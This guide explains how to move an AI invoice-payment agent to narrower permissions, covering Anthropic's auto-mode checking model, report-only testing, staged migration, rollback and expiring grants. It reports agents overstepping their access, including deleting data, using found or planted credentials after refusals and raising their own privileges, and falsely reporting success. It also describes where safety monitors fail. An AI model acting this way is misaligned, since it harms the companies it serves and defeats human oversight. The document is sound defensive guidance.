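Anthropic also redesigned its coding agent after real incidents. The company keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, one tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to an overeager model that was trying to help but did more than the user intended.

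Under the old design, users had to approve each command or turn off approval requests entirely. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had avoided the requests by writing a rule that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

The new design, called auto mode, sorts actions by how much harm they could do. The agent can read files and edit them within its project without asking, because users can review and reverse those edits. A second model checks every other action before it happens. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read, so neither can influence its decisions. Users' broadest rules don't apply while auto mode is on. If the second model refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode returns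 the decision to a person.

In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and the check stopped it.

Anthropic has published figures for both kinds of error. In an early test, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The check usually missed these because it took something the user had said as permission for more than the user meant. In the later experiment with testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

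In a commissioned test, the company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to plant instructions against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeded without auto mode, so the models themselves provided most of the protection, and the test shows little about what auto mode adds.

The check is outside the agent, but it is also a language model and can misjudge a case. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The risk of misjudgment may be acceptable for a coding agent, whose possible actions are too varied to list. Paying an invoice depends on a few conditions that a company can write down exactly, so fixed rules suit the invoice agent better.

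### Ordinary code where no judgement is needed

Much of the invoice agent's work never needed a language model. Suppliers write invoices in many formats, and a model is good at finding the order number in each. Ordinary code is better suited to comparing two amounts, adding up a year's payments and releasing a payment when every condition is true, because it does the same thing each time and can't be redirected by instructions in an email. One developer in *The Perils of Agency* had made a similar change and described the agent as now a "predefined workflow".

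The biggest change to the invoice agent is that it no longer needs permission to pay anyone. It fills in forms, and a payment program, which has its own identity, checks each form and makes the payment. The yearly totals can come from a scheduled report that goes only to the tax accountant. For the quarterly check, the agent copies the figures from suppliers' statements into forms, and a program compares those figures with the payment history.

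The payment program must check each form against information the agent can't change. If it paid whatever the forms requested, the agent would still control the money indirectly. The program therefore takes the bank details from the supplier's record and the unpaid balance from the purchasing system, and the agent can't write to either.

The payment program may reject an invoice for a partial delivery that a person, or the old agent, would have understood. The owner can send such cases to the agent for a written explanation and to a clerk for a decision. This is manageable because about seven invoices a night are mismatched. A bug could also make the program repeat the same mistake 180 times before morning, which is another reason for the nightly limit.

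### The invoice agent before and after

After all seven changes, the permissions look like this:

| Permission | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shared mailbox | Agent, through a former employee's account | Agent, through its own account |
| Read a director's mailbox | Agent | Removed |
| Look up one purchase order | Agent | Agent and payment program, by order number |
| Export all purchase orders | Agent | Removed |
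| Edit suppliers' bank details | Agent | Clerks only, after a phone call |
| Pay approved suppliers | Agent, any amount | Payment program, within the limits; larger payments need a clerk's approval |
| Read the payment history | Agent, at all times | Checking program, four nights a year |
| Export each supplier's yearly total | Agent, at all times | Scheduled report, every January |
| Add a form to the queue | Not needed | Agent |

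Before the redesign, an attacker who took complete control of the agent by email could have stolen $2 million. Such an attacker could still make the agent fill the queue with false forms, but the payment program now acts only on forms that match a real order with an unpaid balance, and it sends the money to the account the supplier already uses. The company might pay some genuine suppliers too early, up to $200,000 in a night, but could deduct the money from later invoices.

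The agent can still leak what it reads if it has any way to send information out, so its account shouldn't be able to send mail or open web pages. The redesign also doesn't prevent some frauds, such as a criminal persuading a clerk to change a supplier's bank details or a supplier billing for goods that never arrived.

The new arrangement is less convenient in small ways. New suppliers wait until morning for their first payment, and someone has to update the limits as prices and order sizes change. Finance staff lose the most, because the old agent tried to help with almost any request they sent to the mailbox. The new one can only fill in forms, so a clerk has to answer the other requests.

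## Moving a running workflow to narrower permissions

The invoice agent's new permissions exist only as a design, and the old agent still pays suppliers every night. The company has to switch to the new arrangement without missing a payment or making one twice. The safest order is to test the new arrangement on copied data, run the new rules in report-only mode, move a small share of the work, increase that share, and only then cancel the old credentials. Token Security's *How to Right-Size Cloud Permissions Without Breaking Workloads* (2026), a vendor's advice on cloud accounts, similarly recommends treating a cut in access as a deployment, done in stages and reversible.

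### Testing on copied data

The first test uses last month's invoices, a payment system that moves no money, and credentials that work only in the test. The team can compare each result with what happened that month. It should also rerun the rare jobs, using the last quarterly check and the totals the tax accountant received in January, because their correct results are already known.

The team also has to test actions that the new permissions should prevent. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran small language models as agents on nine kinds of database. They set up narrower accounts, mostly following each vendor's least-privilege advice. Most of these accounts could no longer drop whole tables but could still delete rows, and on four of the databases the agents destroyed almost as much original data as before. A team that checked only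 that legitimate work still succeeded would have missed this. The invoice agent's tests should therefore include a forged invoice, a duplicate, and an email that orders an immediate payment to a stranger.

### Running the new rules in report-only mode

In report-only mode, the system logs what a new rule would have blocked without blocking it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes such a setting for agents' tool calls. The setting counts the requests whose outcome the new rule would have changed. If the count stays at zero, enforcing the rule shouldn't block the agent's current work.

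A count of zero can mislead if the team writes the report-only rule in the wrong form. AWS allows a request if at least one active rule permits it and none forbids it. Suppose an active rule permits all payments, and the team adds a report-only rule that permits payments up to $10,000. The old rule still permits a payment of $50,000, so the count stays at zero. To see which payments the limit would block, the team has to write it as a rule that forbids payments over $10,000.

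AWS also lets an administrator put the whole set of rules into report-only mode at once. AWS then stops enforcing every rule already in force, which for the invoice agent could include the temporary limit on large payments.

Microsoft's report-only mode for access policies works at sign-in, so it can show whether an agent would still get in, but not which payments a limit would stop. One of its summary views covers only interactive sign-ins, so an agent that uses a stored token probably won't appear there. The administrator should read the sign-in logs instead.

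Replaying old requests is quicker than waiting for new ones. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a tool that checks the past 90 days of access attempts against both the current and the proposed permissions and lists the differences. The tool supports only some services and fails if the project has more than 5,000 logged attempts, or about 55 a day. Because it covers only 90 days, it also misses most yearly jobs.

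For the invoice agent, the company can build its own report-only mode. The old agent keeps paying suppliers while the new agent reads the same emails and fills in forms. The payment program checks each form but records the result in a list instead of paying. Every morning, someone compares the list with the night's real payments. If the program would have blocked a payment that the old agent made, the new limit may be too strict, or the old agent may have paid something it shouldn't have.

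### What an agent does after a refusal

In report-only mode every request still goes through, so the log reliably shows how the agent will behave under the new rule only up to the first request the rule would have refused. Once the rule is in force, the agent gets an error at that point. It may try again, look for another route or report success anyway, and the team should test for all three.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) put a rule checker between five Qwen models and simulated customer-service systems and measured retries. One small model made 271 blocked attempts at 141 different actions when the checker returned only a notice that the request hadn't been carried out, and 144 attempts at 104 actions when the notice also included the broken rule and a hint. Across all five models, the share of refused actions that the agent later completed properly rose from 5.5%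 to 9.1% with the fuller notice. Most refused work therefore still needs a person, so the message to the invoice agent should tell it to leave the invoice for a clerk. The team can test the message by refusing a purchase-order lookup and counting the agent's attempts. More than three would be a reason to set a limit on retries outside the model.

Looking for another route is more dangerous. In one of Kaya and colleagues' database tasks, agents tried to sign in with guessed administrator identities in 127 of 288 trials, but never succeeded. The researchers had also planted a real administrator password in a table. Agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after a refusal. Twenty of those 24 trials involved one model, Qwen3.5-9B, which saw the password in 70 trials.

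These were small models, but a far more capable one did something similar at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task. According to Kaya and colleagues, it found a token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and deleted the storage volume that held the company's live database and some of its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own backups. Switching to new credentials is likely to cause similar mismatches while the old, broader credentials still work, so the new agent should run where it can't read the old ones.

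How an agent responds to a blocked action depends on the platform as well as the model. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with ordinary errors, such as a missing web page or a file they had no permission to read. Agents behaved unsafely in 64.9% of 2,000 runs, and in half of those cases they didn't tell the user. In the test with the unreadable file, the agent could make itself an administrator without a password. GPT-5 raised its own privileges, or tried to, in 14 of 18 runs on one platform but in only 1 of 18 on two others. Other teams' results are therefore a poor guide, and a team should test its own combination of model and platform.

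A good test is to revoke the agent's token in the middle of a job and leave a fake administrator key where the agent could find it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes a similar case, in which an agent had to publish code after its token had been revoked. In one run, it finished the part it still had access for, reported that the rest was blocked, and left commands for the user to run later. Under the scoring guide, the agent would have failed if it had borrowed a colleague's token, even if it had admitted this afterwards. The invoice agent should have to meet the same standard.

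False reports of success are the hardest to notice, because nobody looks for a problem. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, showed six models 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, sometimes because the agent lacked permission. The models claimed an unsupported success in 22.8% of responses. Telling the models to be transparent reduced this to 9.3%, and a report with separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action reduced it to 0.8%. In the first three models tested, the false claims came mostly from prompts that forced a choice or asked the model to conceal the failure, and they were rare under neutral prompts. A nightly job with neutral instructions should therefore produce false claims at a rate below 22.8%, but adding the four fields takes almost no work.

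Even a well-designed report shouldn't be the only check. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), among agents that explicitly signalled completion, 75.8% of failures on one set of simulated tasks were false claims of success. Confident closing messages also misled the language models that judged the results. The team should check the invoice agent's count of forms against the number in the queue, and the program's list of payments against the bank's.

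### Moving a share of the work

The company can move the work one group of suppliers at a time. The payment system would keep a list assigning each supplier to either the old agent or the new payment program, and would refuse that supplier's payments from the other. The company should first move suppliers who can tolerate a day's delay, including some with unusual invoices, such as the one that quotes prices without tax.

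If 5% of the work moves first, the new arrangement handles about nine invoices a night, or 63 in a week. Even if all 63 go well, the true error rate could be as high as 3 ÷ 63, or nearly 5%, by the same statistical rule that gave the upper limit on misuse. At full volume, that rate would mean almost nine wrong payments a night. Three weeks in report-only mode cover about 3,780 invoices, which gives much better evidence about ordinary decisions. Moving a small share first is useful mainly because it shows how the agent reacts to real refusals while few invoices are at risk.

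It also keeps the manual fallback realistic. At ten minutes each, nine invoices would take a clerk an hour and a half. A quarter of the work would take one clerk about a full day, and all of it would take four clerks. Before each increase, the owner should confirm that enough clerks are available and that their own accounts give them the access they need.

### Unfinished tasks

Each group of suppliers should move in the morning, after the night's run has ended. Some work will still be open, including 23 invoices waiting for a purchase order. Someone has to decide whether to finish, hand over or reverse each unfinished task.

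The waiting invoices are easy to hand over because nobody has paid them. The new agent should read the original emails rather than the old agent's notes, which could contain a planted instruction. If the old agent has paid an invoice but not yet marked it as paid, it should do so before the switch. If it has started to change a supplier's bank details, a clerk should reverse the change and ring the supplier, because the new agent won't have permission to complete the change.

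If the connection failed before the bank confirmed a payment, the outcome is unknown, and sending the payment again might pay the supplier twice. LEANGUARD keeps such an action reserved and doesn't retry it automatically. Many payment systems also accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the system recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

A language model shouldn't choose this key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an unnecessary second one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the second was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 chose correctly every time. Ordinary code can build the key from the supplier's number and the invoice number instead. Since the old agent may have used different keys, the payment system should also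 refuse any second payment for the same invoice, and a clerk should check the bank's records for payments whose outcome is still unknown.

### Who may order a rollback

Rolling back to the old agent restores its excess access, so it's better to try smaller remedies first, such as correcting one limit or sending the affected invoices to clerks. If there are signs of an attack, the old agent shouldn't return, and clerks should do its work.

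Anyone in accounts payable should be able to stop the new payment program, because stopping it usually causes no more than a day's delay. Only the head of accounts payable or a named deputy should be able to order a return to the old agent. The platform administrator then restores the configuration from the record made before the change. At night, the administrator on call can stop the program but should leave the decision about whether to return to the old agent until morning.

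Some stops can be automatic. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The payment program could also halt as soon as it receives two forms for the same invoice. The team should practise the whole rollback once on the test copy. Restoring a permission won't recover a payment sent to the wrong account, so the plan also needs the bank's emergency number.

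### Keeping emergency grants temporary

Suppose on 25 March the purchasing system starts using longer order numbers, and the agent's lookup tool finds nothing. The quickest repair would be to restore the agent's permission to export all purchase orders. If nobody later removes that permission, the company will have undone part of the redesign because of a formatting change.

An emergency grant should cover only the permission needed to solve the problem and, where possible, go to a clerk instead of the agent. The system that issues the grant should end it automatically, for example at noon the next working day, when staff are there to take over. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want delegated permissions to have expiry timers and a record of who granted what, and say agents must not be able to change their own privileges. Token Security advises companies to plan for temporary,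 logged exceptions, because without them people leave broad access in place all year.

The owner should have to give a new reason for each renewal. If the owner has to renew the same grant twice, the design is probably wrong, and the team should repair the lookup tool or change the agent's normal permissions.

### The invoice agent's plan

The plan starts on 1 February 2027, when last quarter's check and January's supplier totals are available for comparison. Until the old agent stops, people still have to approve its large payments.

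| Dates | Step | Go on if | Turn back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 February | Test on copied data; give the payroll export its own payment key | Every test passes, including the quarterly and yearly jobs | A forbidden action succeeds |
| 15 February–7 March | Report-only mode for all invoices | The team can explain every difference, and clerks would get at most 20 invoices a night | The program would have made a wrong payment |
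| 8–14 March | Move 5% of the work | At most 5% of payments are late | There is one wrong or double payment, or the agent tries another route |
| 15–21 March | Move 25% | Same | Same |
| 22–31 March | Move everything; pause the old agent | Same, and a clerk's sample confirms the quarterly check on 31 March | Same |
| 1 April | Cancel the old credentials and close the former employee's account | Every old credential fails, that day and again on 5 April | The old agent can't return; clerks take over if necessary |
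| January 2028 | First yearly report under the new arrangement | The tax accountant confirms the totals | A clerk compiles them |

If too many payments are late but none is wrong, the team should stay at the current stage and fix the cause. A late payment costs far less than a wrong one, so it doesn't justify restoring the old access. The report-only weeks include the end of February, so the team can check the $200,000 nightly limit on a busy day.

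The payroll export gets its new key in February so that it can use the key for two monthly paydays before the old one is cancelled. On 1 April, the treasury administrator cancels the old key, and the platform administrator revokes the old account's tokens. Someone then tries a harmless request, such as reading one record, through each of the old agent's stored connections. Each request should be refused. They repeat this test on 5 April because a revoked token can keep working for a while. They should also check the logs for attempts to use the old account, especially at 1 a.m. and at the end of each month.

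Keeping the old access until the yearly job has run in January 2028 would leave the agent able to edit bank details and make payments for nine more months, only to protect one spreadsheet. The team has already compared the new report with last January's totals, and a clerk could compile the figures by hand if the report failed.

### Netflix's Repokid

Netflix was removing unused permissions from ordinary software years before companies commonly ran AI agents. In a 2018 talk, Netflix security engineer Travis McPeak explained that manual permission reviews can't keep up with how quickly developers release software. Netflix therefore automated the work for its applications on Amazon's cloud.

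Netflix's tool Repokid removes an application's permission to use cloud services that it hasn't been using. By default, Repokid skips accounts less than 90 days old. Administrators can exclude an application whose rare jobs may not appear in the logs, and they can schedule a removal, which by default gives people seven days to object. Repokid also saves earlier versions of each set of permissions, which an administrator can restore with a single command. If one permission seems especially dangerous, Repokid can find every account that has it and remove only that permission.

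Repokid can leave an application with permissions it doesn't use, because its data records usage by service rather than by individual action, as Policy Sentry's *Comparison to other tools* points out. An application that only reads files could keep its permission to delete them, so McPeak's claim in *Netflix's layered approach to reducing risk of credential compromise* that applications "converge to least privilege" under this system is too strong. Amazon now has its own tool that detects unused permissions, according to AWS's *Least Privilege Review*, but Repokid is still a useful model because it made removing permissions routine and easy to reverse.

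Its notice period, saved versions and exclusions for rare jobs would all suit agents. But an exclusion covers the whole account, so excluding the invoice agent for the sake of one yearly job would preserve all its excess access. Excluding only the permission that the job needs would be better.

Like the cloud providers' reports, Repokid can't identify permissions that an agent uses but doesn't need, so it would have left the invoice agent able to export all purchase orders. It also relies on people noticing when a removal breaks something, and they may not notice if the agent finds another way to do the task. For agents, automatic removal is best limited to permissions with no recorded use and no known purpose, such as access to the director's mailbox.

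### Keeping access narrow

The invoice agent's permissions will grow again unless each has an expiry date. The owner should get a reminder a month ahead, with a copy to the deputy. Permissions should expire on an ordinary working morning, not at the end of a month.

Approvals should expire too. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) tested attacks that exploit approvals left over from earlier tasks. With GPT-4.1, 27.9% of attacks succeeded when one approval covered all later uses of a tool. The rate fell to 2.9% when an approval covered only the exact file or record, and to zero when the agent couldn't reuse approvals. But people then have to approve legitimate actions again in each new task. For the invoice agent this is a small burden, because a clerk's approval of a payment to a new supplier should apply to that invoice alone.

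A change in the agent's work, such as a new tool, a new group of people who use the output, an edit to the instructions or a new owner, should prompt a review even before the expiry date. Microsoft recommends keeping a record that explains every allowed and refused action. If refusals become more frequent, the agent's work may have changed without anyone telling the owner. Reviewers should also check which old permissions the new work makes unnecessary, since people rarely volunteer to give any up. Because the invoice agent always uses the vendor's newest model, the team should repeat the refusal tests after every model update.

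When the company retires any agent, it should follow the same steps as for an orphaned one and revoke the agent's access in every system it used. It should stop adding connections as soon as it decides to retire the agent. Will Pocknell of the technology company Insight, quoted by IT Brew, warns about settings that make one company's cloud trust tokens issued by another's. These settings can remain after the agent's account is gone. Retiring the invoice agent leaves a similar risk, because the payment program acts on forms in the queue. If that program keeps running after the agent is retired, an administrator has to make sure that nobody else can add forms to the queue.
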